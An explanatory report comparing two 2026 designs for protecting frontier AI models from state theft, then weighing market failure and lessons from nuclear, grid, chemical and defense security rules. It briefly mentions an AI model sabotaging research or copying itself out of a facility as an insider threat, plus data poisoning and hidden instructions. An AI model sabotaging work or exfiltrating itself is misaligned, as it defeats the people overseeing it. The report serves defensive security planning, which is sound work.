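Two designs from 2026 describe what a facility would need to stop an OC5 operation, the kind that a leading state can mount only a handful of times a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network where people and AI systems could keep developing new models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restricted building that only runs finished models. Both designs disconnect the machines that hold the weights from the internet and limit what can leave. RAND's design is much less flexible but gives attackers fewer ways in.

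### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. By then about 100 people were working on the technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and staff from data center firms. The contributors listed in its acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Their help gives the draft some practical credibility, but it doesn't mean they endorse every requirement or that their companies will adopt the standard.

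The expected attackers are those in RAND's OC5 class. The main intended user is a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally, so it would lose less by keeping the model away from customers and the internet.

Besides the weights, the standard protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data fed into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the text it produces, which an attacker could use to train a copy. Its goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas RAND's 2024 levels covered only theft of the weights. It also counts a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically against that threat.

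The controls are an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, where many entries have blanks to fill in. Control SC-29, for example, requires an organization to use diverse technologies for whichever components it chooses. The SL5 overlay fills in that blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and specifies at least two from different manufacturers. It adapts 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's families in this way, so a company that already follows SP 800-53 can see what it would have to add.

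Besides these 43 controls, SL5 would require an operator to have most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and later versions will build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. By comparison, an outline from NIST (2026) for one of its AI overlays assumes only that the organization has the catalog's moderate baseline.

Thiergart and colleagues started with these controls because an operator can't add them quickly. It has to construct a shielded building, persuade a chipmaker to change a design, and recruit and vet staff years before it needs the protection. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company could then put off the most disruptive restrictions until its models were valuable enough to justify them.

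Even that schedule may be too slow. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 may exist before any facility that provides it. This seems likely on the current path, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's introduction to the project.

### An isolated network with closed areas inside

The network at the center of the standard is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several buildings, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, if encrypted lines connect them and every building meets the same requirements. An air gap isn't enough by itself, since RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation would probably cross one at an average technology company.

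The most sensitive models stay in smaller, more tightly closed areas called Weight Enclaves. Each occupies a single site and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Training, fine-tuning and any research on a model's internal workings take place there. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which would be a large change for researchers who are used to trying something, looking at the result and trying again.

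The rules are looser in the rest of the network, where most experiments would run. Suppose a model in the enclave generates an idea for a faster training method. It could send out a short plan, which less capable models would turn into code and test on a confined machine. The company would keep its best model inside the enclave without reviewing every line of experimental code by hand.

### Controls for the site, network, suppliers and staff

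A spy near the building might try to pick up the signals chips emit as they work. To prevent this, the standard is partly based on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, and special power equipment keeps signals from leaking out through the electricity supply. The racks in an enclave have a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure the racks need quite that much.

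An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, even if nobody notices the attempt. The standard doesn't set a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the threat the company expects.

The cap also works only if a model's useful output is much smaller than the model itself, which may not be true of automated research. If 10,000 copies of a model each sent out 50 tokens a second, the traffic would come to about 16 megabits per second, enough to copy out a 2-terabyte model in under 12 days. The company would have to keep most of that text inside the enclave, for instance by sending out only the model's conclusions and not its working notes.

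Training one model at several sites becomes much harder under these rules. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly over a network, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates this way once a day, whereas developers who train across sites today exchange them almost in real time. A company that couldn't get enough power at one site might have to choose between SL5 and a larger training run.

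Other traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If a state has tampered with one device or knows of a flaw in it, the other still protects the data. This arrangement helps much less against a state that can compromise both manufacturers. The standard does not settle whether any long-distance line can be safe enough.

Tampered hardware is harder to deal with because there is so much hardware to inspect. The operator has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, make them pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It also tests a sample of accelerators to check that their security features work. Sampling works well for finding a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered chips. If a state altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, an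 operator that tested 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of testing any of the altered ones, and the test might not detect the alteration.

Outside data gets similar treatment, because an attacker could have planted something in it. The operator holds it in a physically separate staging area until software has checked it for poisoned samples and hidden instructions, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing detector can reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. For now, the main benefit of this control is that the operator could add a better detector to it if researchers develop one.

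The workforce rules are meant to counter bribery and planted agents. Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at the higher ones. Only people at the top level may enter the shielded areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. A state would therefore have to recruit two people, or recruit one and deceive the other. Private background checks are much more limited than the government's, so the Task Force thinks companies may need government help with vetting.

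Defenses against sabotage are less developed. The draft includes availability as a goal, but leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several protected areas share, and what backup the encryption devices need. These devices stop all traffic when they fail, which protects secrets but could let a saboteur halt work by disabling one.

### What current chips can't yet do

The standard's most demanding requirements are for the accelerators. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose computer called the host controls the accelerators and can read their memory, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to reach the weights. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until a separate service has checked an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The service then releases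 the key, and the program can read the weights in protected memory, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its own products.

The security company Irregular explains in a white paper written with Anthropic that the model works on unencrypted data and weights inside the protected area, which is supposed to be invisible from outside. Anyone who gets into that area, through a design flaw or by physically opening the chip, may be able to read the data and weights.

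An SL5 accelerator would control access to its own memory and could block the host's access even if an intruder fully controlled the host. It would also encrypt its links to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so a flaw there could undermine both. Makers of commercial chips also don't design against physical attacks.

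Signed code leaves another gap, because an intruder might combine approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that gets data out. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by checking the order of operations. A company could instead run only large blocks of operations that it has already checked as a whole. It would not have to wait for a chipmaker, but its engineers might have considerably more work.

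Encryption also has to keep up with the hardware. The links inside a single rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips carry 260 terabytes per second, twice as much as in the previous generation, Blackwell, according to VentureBeat. The chips exchange data constantly, so any delay from encryption would affect them.

Protection against physical attack may take longest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance that could hold off a state would take 18 months to four years. Work begun in July 2026 would finish between January 2028 and July 2030, and the later date would miss the Task Force's target. The agenda also notes that the US government's main standard for encryption hardware, FIPS 140-3, doesn't explicitly address state attackers. The SL5 Standard uses FIPS 140-3 for the devices between buildings, but leaves open whether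 they need the NSA's stricter certification instead.

A chipmaker has to include all these features before it sends a design to the factory. Operators can't add them to chips they have already bought, so the chips companies buy now will partly determine whether they can reach SL5 by 2029.

### RAND's secure inference data center

The SL5 Standard adds controls to a facility that still has to do many different things. In March 2026, a RAND researcher and a security consultant argued in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that there is a limit to how much security this approach can provide (Comer and Young, 2026). They started with the losses that a facility must prevent and removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design has custom equipment, software that doesn't change, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Users would have to accept delays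 and interruptions.

RAND's design for a secure inference data center, published that August, has very similar constraints. It aims to meet SL5 and protect trained models, algorithms and users' data from the most advanced states. Its three main technical defenses are partitioning, data diodes and formal verification.

Partitioning divides the system into parts that can exchange data only through a few fixed routes, so an intruder who takes over the part that receives questions still can't read the weights, which are stored in another part.

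A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one uses an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no hardware to send light back, so no software flaw can reverse the link's direction. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so engineers usually have to send data more than once or add extra data that can be used to repair errors.

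Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification. Ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs, because there are usually far too many to try them all. A 10-byte message can take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different values, and a machine that tested a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years. A proof covers every case, but only for what the specification describes, so it may not cover a radio signal from the chip or a rule that the designers forgot to write down.

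Proofs are also much easier for small components than for large ones. RAND's design keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods for the components that most need to be reliable, including the protocols that separate parts of the system use to communicate. No one could realistically prove that a language model will never respond badly to some cleverly worded text.

### One query from entry to answer

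This simplified example shows how such barriers could work together, though a finished facility might arrange them differently. Suppose an official at an emergency agency wants the model to compare two evacuation plans.

The official types the question at a terminal outside the protected part of the facility. A small checking device accepts plain text up to a fixed length and discards everything else. It therefore blocks files that contain malicious code and malformed messages designed to exploit a flaw in the software behind it. Because the device does so little, engineers have a realistic chance of proving that it always follows this rule.

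The question then passes through a data diode that only lets data in. An intruder who controls the terminal could submit their own questions but couldn't extract the weights by that route.

On the other side, accelerators run a fixed program on a fixed model. Malware that arrived with the hardware couldn't contact its makers over the internet or download more tools. Administrators can't log in from outside, so stealing their passwords, as Volt Typhoon did, would be of little use without a way into the building. Restrictions on visitors and deliveries make it harder to get in, though someone still has to install the machines and load the model.

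The answer passes through a second checker, which limits its length, and leaves through an outbound diode. The diode keeps an attacker from sending commands in through the exit, but it doesn't detect stolen data hidden in an answer, so the facility also has to limit how much text leaves. At 1,000 answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 2,700 years, even if all of the text were stolen data. A short secret, such as an encryption key, could still fit in a single answer.

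These barriers protect much less against misuse by people who are allowed to ask questions. A checker that accepts plain text will accept a request for help with a crime just as it accepts a question about evacuation routes. A facility would need other safeguards against this misuse, such as a record of who asked what.

### Why it suits a finished model better than training

A finished model needs little from outside the facility. Its weights don't change, its software can stay the same for months, and a question and its answer take up a few kilobytes. Engineers can therefore make the facility's connections to the outside very narrow and specify exactly what may pass through them.

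Training, by contrast, would require a wider opening and frequent changes to software that is supposed to stay fixed. Researchers change the code constantly, bring in huge quantities of data and save checkpoints. When the model stops improving, they also have to find out why, which often means looking at details that nobody thought to record in advance.

Hardware failures are also easier to handle in inference than in training. If one server breaks, the others can keep serving users until technicians make a scheduled visit. In training, a single failure can interrupt the whole run, and a site with almost no staff would lose a lot of expensive computing time waiting for repairs.

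These restrictions also limit who could use the finished model. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It seems poorly suited to emergency response if the service is as slow and intermittent as Comer and Young envisage, because an agency may need an answer within minutes. The agency could use the model to prepare plans in advance, but it would want another system during an emergency.

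### Cost, lost productivity and readiness

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing, training and internally using a company's most sensitive models | Running finished models for national security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Likely main costs | Shielded buildings, new chip features, vetted staff, slower research | Custom engineering, formal proofs, a building with few other uses |
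| Effect on users | No interactive coding near the weights, work from shielded rooms, little or no training across sites | Limited connectivity, fixed software, possibly slow or intermittent service |
| Lead time | Target of 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | Proven technology available now, but detailed design and prototypes still to come |
| Readiness | Preliminary draft with major open questions | Published architecture |

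The two designs could be used together. A company might develop a model under the SL5 Standard, then take it on an encrypted drive to a secure inference data center for a government customer. Neither design would suit a public chatbot, because the SL5 Network has no components that the public can reach and millions of users would find RAND's restrictions intolerable. A company that sells public access to its best model will therefore have to keep copies of it under weaker protection.

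Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the cost of SL5 in dollars. Lost computing time could cost far more than the extra staff. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, and the two-person rule would raise that to ten, a small expense beside the cost of a campus like Abilene. With the campus's capital cost spread over five years, restrictions that left it idle for an extra 10 percent of the time would waste more than $600 million a year.

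Slower research might matter more to a company than either expense, and it is harder to estimate. Anthropic built its prototype of a highly secured research system partly to measure this slowdown. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, argues that the slowdown would be worse if a company waited to prepare, because its engineers would have to work with hastily assembled tools instead of ones adapted to their needs. That is plausible and supports the Task Force's emphasis on preparation, although a company that prepares early also pays for protection it may never switch on.

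SL3 could arrive much sooner than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, which a company could introduce over six to 12 months. SL5 takes years because of construction and chip design, even though the SL5 draft has only about a sixth as many controls.

RAND's claim that its facility can be built today needs some qualification. Data diodes and formally verified components already exist, but combining them into a working data center for a frontier model is a separate task, and RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. Physically protecting the chips may be less of an obstacle in this design, which relies heavily on keeping attackers away from the machines, but that protection would still matter if a technician or guard were working for another state.

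Some of the practical work has begun. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and that Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure clusters. Gabriel Kulp is starting to build and test secure computing equipment at RAND, according to his profile from MATS, a research training program.

### Can any working facility hold out?

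Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their view is worth taking seriously because a model in daily use has to exist somewhere in unencrypted form, staff have to maintain the machines, and suppliers have to provide the parts. The attacking state needs only one combination of weaknesses that works, and it may know of kinds of attack that the designers have never seen.

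Companies may also build something weaker and call it SL5. Isolation and supplier checks will probably be the most unpopular requirements, because they slow researchers down and delay construction, so managers will be tempted to make exceptions. Under the draft standard, a company's own security officials would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate would provide meaningful assurance. It probably would not unless someone outside the company can check it.

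Supporters can reply that a facility doesn't have to be impregnable to be worth building. In explaining the underlying controls, NIST claims only that diverse equipment gives the attacker more work and that tamper protection makes it slower and more expensive to study or alter a chip. The definition of SL5 also requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most operations of this kind.

Making the facility harder to attack could greatly reduce the number of attacks. If only an OC5 operation could succeed, a state would have to choose the facility over nearly all its other targets. Delaying a theft also helps, because a model loses value as others catch up.

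This seems a sound argument for spending a good deal on security, but it is weaker for some assets. Delay achieves less for unreleased models, which can keep their value longer. The attacker's costs may also fall, since a state that has found a way into one facility could reuse it against others with the same design. A strong building would also do little to protect algorithmic insights, because researchers still know them when they leave.

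Neither design is publicly known to have withstood an attack by a state. Deliberate tests would reveal more about their security than several years without a known breach would. SP 800-53 calls for organizations to test whether data can get out, and the SL5 draft lets each company decide how often. Hired attackers with a few million dollars could show that a facility fails against an OC4 operation. If they failed to get in, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that the facility could stop a state willing to spend $1 billion.

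## Why might companies underinvest in security, and what have security rules in other industries achieved?

A company that builds an SL5 facility pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who neither own the company nor buy anything from it. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality, and it is the main reason to doubt that AI companies will buy enough security on their own. The US government has faced the same problem with nuclear plants, the power grid, chemical plants and defense contractors. Its rules seem to have worked best where someone other than the company checked the defenses. But the evidence is limited, and even the nuclear rules don't require a company to withstand an attack by a foreign government.

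### The market-failure argument

A profit-seeking firm buys a security measure if it reduces the firm's own expected loss by more than it costs. The expected loss is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do. Society gains from the measure if it reduces everyone's expected loss by more than it costs.

Suppose a security measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by p. A theft would cost the firm L and everyone else E. The firm buys the measure if p × L is greater than C, but society gains if p × (L + E) is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose the measure costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the firm $2 billion and others $10 billion. The firm would not buy the measure, because it would prevent only $200 million a year of the firm's own expected losses, but society would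 gain, because it would prevent $1.2 billion a year in total.

| | Damage from one theft | Expected loss avoided each year | Cost of the measure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the firm | $2 billion | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million worse off |
| For society, including the firm | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $500 million | $700 million better off |

The firm declines even if its managers have estimated the risk perfectly. It would decline any measure that reduced risk by the same amount and cost more than $200 million, although society would gain from any that cost less than $1.2 billion. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, a 2018 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls this "rational underinvestment" and warns that firms in critical infrastructure may impose especially large losses on the wider economy.

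Losses to outsiders don't justify unlimited spending on security. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extended a standard model of security budgets to include these losses, and found that counting them raises the best budget by at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss. If the yearly chance of theft were 20 percent and outsiders would lose $10 billion, their expected loss would be $2 billion, and the firm should spend at most $740 million more than it would to protect only itself. This limit depends on how the model relates spending to risk. It may fit poorly when a security measure does little until it is complete, such as isolating a network, where one forgotten connection can undo the protection.

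Competition can make a firm turn down even security measures that would otherwise pay for themselves. Suppose a measure costs $150 million a year and saves the firm $200 million in expected losses, but also slows its research, so that it loses $100 million of business to a competitor that doesn't adopt it. The firm would be $50 million worse off, so it would decline. If both firms adopted the measure and neither lost business to the other, each would be $50 million better off. Both might therefore welcome a rule requiring the measure, even though neither would adopt it alone.

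The Institute for Progress (2025), an American think tank, thinks AI developers are in this position, and that a company that spent enough to stop China's best hackers would risk falling behind. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), offers some support. It cites former employees of leading developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow down. Their accounts show that some staff saw this pressure, but not how much it weakened security.

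Customers also can't easily see how secure a developer is. If two AI services look alike and both companies have the usual certificates, the more careful company can't charge extra for stronger protection. IAPS argues that a security standard for AI data centers would let companies prove their security to customers, insurers and investors. Such a standard would help most with risks that customers care about, such as leaks of their own data. A chatbot customer loses little if a foreign state secretly copies the model, and so has little reason to pay more to prevent it.

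### Would companies protect their most valuable property anyway?

The opposing argument is that developers have little need for a government to tell them to protect their most valuable property. Mitch and colleagues note that the leading developers have money, technical expertise and reputations to protect, and that several have published security commitments. Anthropic's hardening effort in 2026 suggests that a company will sometimes pay a lot for protection. In the worked example, a firm that expected to lose more than $5 billion from a theft would buy the $500 million measure out of self-interest, and a leading model's weights might well be worth that much to their owner.

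A developer whose model weights are stolen may lose less than the weights are worth, because it still has its copy and can go on selling access to it. It loses money if the thief competes with it or passes the model to someone who does. A state that used the model only to break into foreign networks might cost the developer almost nothing, while the state's victims could lose billions. Developers therefore have a stronger financial incentive to guard against commercial spies than against intelligence services.

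A theft damages a developer's reputation only if people learn of it. The developer may never discover it, or may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about its 2023 breach. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a stolen model helped cause a disaster that cost more than that, the owners would lose their investment and other people would bear the rest of the losses.

Better security at one company may also just send the attacker to another. If a rival state wants a frontier model and doesn't care whose, a developer that hardens its facility protects itself more than it protects the country. It could even spend more on security than is worthwhile for society, and the country would still be only as safe as its least careful leading developer.

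Companies therefore probably have enough incentive to defend against ordinary criminals, but too little to pay for the expensive measures that would stop a state. This is a judgment, because nobody has measured the losses to others that the argument depends on. Weak private incentives also don't mean the government would do better. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

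### Four industries with security rules

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes according to their text, or eight according to one of their tables. The four examined here protect nuclear plants, the electric grid, chemical facilities and sensitive information held by defense contractors. The others cover classified information held by contractors, health records, payment cards and cloud services for the government.

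These rules exist for different reasons. Nuclear and chemical plants have them because an attack could kill people with no connection to the company. The grid needs common rules because one careless utility can cause blackouts for its neighbors. Defense contractors must follow rules because they hold government secrets. All three reasons could apply to a frontier AI company, depending on what its models can do and who uses them.

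| Industry | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency | NRC inspectors | Notices of violation, fines, and orders to change, suspend or revoke a license |
| Electric grid | An industry body, with the approval of a federal regulator | The industry body and the regulator | Penalties under a 2005 law |
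| Chemical facilities | The Department of Homeland Security | The department's own staff, until 2023 | Required corrections, but no enforcement since 2023 |
| Defense contractors | The Defense Department, through its contracts | At first the contractors themselves, now outside assessors for many of them | Loss of eligibility for contracts |

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well regulated companies resist attacks. Most of their evidence is about whether companies follow the rules, and a skilled hacker can still breach a company that follows all of them.

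### Nuclear plants and the design basis threat

A nuclear plant must be able to defeat a specified attack, called the design basis threat. The NRC defines it by the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. At a power plant, the attackers' aim is sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft. The design basis threat gives everyone the same definition of the attacker a site must stop. RAND's attacker classes are meant to do the same for AI.

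The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests plants against this threat with mock attacks, as its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes. Inspectors first study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios that probe the plant's weak points, with advice from active-duty special operations troops. A mock force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while a second team of guards protects the real plant. Each site goes through this every three years, normally with two exercises per visit.

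In 2025, the NRC and the plants completed 33 exercises. The defenders succeeded in 30, failed in two and had a marginal result in one. Three more exercises were canceled because of weather or a government shutdown. Failures have ranged from zero to two a year since 2018.

The record was much worse in the 1990s. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998 and that 27 of them (47 percent) failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman, who works for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, criticizes the NRC but accepts that plants have improved significantly, and he puts the recent failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent a year.

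This is the best evidence of the rules' effect in any of the four industries, because it measures whether the defense worked rather than whether the paperwork was complete. It doesn't prove that testing caused the improvement, because after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC also assumed a larger attacking force and tested plants more often, and owners had their own reasons to worry about terrorism.

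The NRC's inspection results are harder to interpret. Inspectors reported 64 security problems in 2025, 48 percent fewer than in 2024, although inspections fell only from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes the drop partly to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and partly to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025, it told inspectors to carry out only the minimum number of checks unless a plant was performing badly. The figures can't be used to separate the effect of better security from that of less inspection.

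Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 problems at power plants, from only 26 inspections, while access control had three problems in 53 inspections. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity problems to fall as the plants' programs mature. Surprisingly, it rated nearly all of the year's findings, and every failed mock attack since 2018, as having very low security significance.

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running the mock attacks after 2028 and instead observe one exercise run by each plant. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), they also dropped labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", and cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said the NRC would still choose the target inside the plant. He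 argued that owners know their sites best and could make the exercises more realistic. He also argued that both sides would learn more if they stopped worrying about who had won.

Lyman objects that a company that tests itself has many chances to bias the exercise in its own favor. He notes that the industry proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and that the NRC's staff had not offered it to the commissioners as an option this time. Both sides have a point about learning, but outsiders who want to know whether a plant can stop an attack need a test result from someone the plant doesn't employ.

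The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also proposed replacing many detailed rules with broader performance goals. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that this would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the proposal a way for owners to save money by weakening their plants' protection. Whoever is right, the proposal shows that strict rules can be loosened even when the danger they were meant to address hasn't changed.

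### The electric grid

The grid's rules were voluntary at first. In 1965, a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. Utilities then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote standards but had no legal power to enforce them, and some companies didn't fully follow them. After another huge blackout in 2003, and with NERC itself asking for stronger powers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made the standards enforceable.

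Today NERC's members develop security standards covering both physical attacks and hacking, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and makes them binding. This uses the industry's knowledge, but it also lets companies help decide how strict their own rules are. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The review found that the cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organization.

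The history is good evidence that voluntary rules left gaps, since even the body that ran them wanted legal backing. It is much weaker evidence that mandatory rules stop state hackers. Volt Typhoon got into American energy companies long after the 2005 law, though the standards apply only to the bulk power system and may not have covered some of the networks it entered. Nobody knows how many intrusions the rules prevented.

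### Chemical facilities

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to sites with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site, so an attack could do far more harm to neighbors than to the owner.

The rules set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, and let each facility decide how to meet them. High-risk facilities assessed their weaknesses and wrote security plans, which Homeland Security staff reviewed and helped improve. This flexibility was useful because the sites differed. For a university that stored dangerous chemicals in one laboratory, for example, better locks on that building would make more sense than a fence around the campus.

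The regime struggled to keep up with hackers. A 2020 GAO review found that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some facilities no longer considered it relevant to them. AI hardware and software change much faster than chemical plants, so an AI standard left unrevised for ten years would be of little use.

In 2023, Congress let the legal authority for the rules expire. Companies could still follow their security plans, but CISA, the part of Homeland Security that ran the program, could no longer require them to. Mitch and colleagues report no comparison of security spending before and after the lapse, so their work doesn't show how much companies spend without the rules. The lapse mainly shows that security rules can end because legislators fail to renew them.

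### Defense contractors

Defense Department contracts require companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information to meet cybersecurity requirements. For years, companies could confirm their own compliance in writing, and they had an obvious reason to do so because they otherwise risked losing the contract.

In 2019, the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and some were poor at finding and fixing software flaws. These are basic protections that a company would want even if foreign spies were not targeting it.

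The department then began to rely less on the contractors' word. Many now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. The audit is strong evidence against self-certification, at least in an industry with many small companies. The value of the outside assessments is less certain, because Mitch and colleagues give no figures on breaches before and after the change.

Similarly, the health sector's regulator relied mostly on self-assessment in the early years, then audited a sample of organizations and found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' records. The people who signed these assessments may have been sincere, because a company can believe it has a control that is missing from half its machines.

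The contractor rules have also led some small companies, which often have no security staff of their own, to stop seeking defense work. In AI, expensive security rules could likewise protect the largest developers from new competitors.

### What a working regime needs

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a way to enforce the rules. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply. They based this conclusion on comparing cases rather than on a statistical test, but most of the failures they describe fit it.

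Leadership includes legal authority, expertise and enough staff. NERC lacked legal authority before 2005, and the chemical program lost it in 2023. The office that enforces the health privacy rules had the authority, but at one point it had only 60 investigators for more than a million organizations.

Rules can be prescriptive, telling a company exactly what to do, or they can set an outcome and leave the method open. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule such as "Block all outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it" in an afternoon, but companies may comply with such rules and stop thinking about what an attacker would do. A required outcome such as "Prevent a leading state from copying the weights" lets engineers choose the best method, but the inspector has to judge whether that method would work against an attack that hasn't happened. Many regimes mix the two, and an AI regime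 would probably have to as well.

Checks need to be independent and competent. Companies that handle payment cards have to pass automated network scans. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Slow checks can also backfire. The FedRAMP program took so long to approve cloud services that some government departments used unapproved ones.

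In the worked example, the measure would leave the firm $300 million a year worse off, so the firm has a financial reason to adopt it only if the expected annual penalty for refusing is larger. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance each year of catching the violation, the fine would have to exceed $600 million. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to exceed $3 billion. More frequent inspections therefore allow smaller fines. A regulator could also threaten to withdraw a license or contract, or publish the names of violators, but publishing details of their security weaknesses would help attackers.

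Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem, and penalize serious, repeated or willful violations. That is sensible if the company cooperates, but a developer that expects only a series of deadlines could put off an expensive measure for years.

Mitch and colleagues add that rules should match each company's risk and resources, and that regulators should consult the companies they regulate. They use these lessons to design four approaches for AI, ranging from binding federal standards to voluntary cooperation.

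### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

US nuclear security rules, the most tempting model for AI, exclude the attacker that matters most here, a foreign state. Under a federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a reactor's owner doesn't have to take measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* contains the same exemption for reactors licensed by a newer process. The exemption is reasonable for missiles and bombers, which the armed forces are there to stop. But the armed forces don't block foreign hackers from reaching a company's network, so AI rules would have to specify how much of a state's attack a private operator must be able to withstand and who deals with the rest.

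A design basis threat for AI would also go out of date faster. The number of armed people who might storm a power plant changes slowly, so a test every three years may be enough. Hackers can get a better AI model or discover a new software flaw in any month, and the operator keeps changing its own hardware and code, so a facility that stops a mock attack might fail the same test a few months later.

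AI regulators would also get less feedback than electricity regulators. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were obvious to everyone, and they gave legislators a reason to act and engineers something to investigate. A model theft can go unnoticed, so security rules could fail for years without anyone knowing. Regulators also have little experience of how much harm a theft would do, so it is hard to decide how much protection companies should have to buy.

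A reactor also stays in one place and usually has one operator, while an AI developer can copy a model overnight to another company's servers in another state. A license for the original building would not cover the copy. Several firms may also share control of one site, as at Abilene. The NRC can threaten to close a plant, but a rule attached to government contracts would have little force over an AI developer that earned most of its money elsewhere. Strict rules might drive some AI business abroad, which is less of a concern with a power plant that serves the surrounding region.

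Frontier AI would be easier to regulate in one way, because it has only a handful of developers, while the health privacy rules cover more than a million organizations. A regulator could assign a permanent team to each developer and write requirements for its systems. But the government would still have to find inspectors who understood both AI hardware and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and the companies they inspected would be trying to hire the same people.

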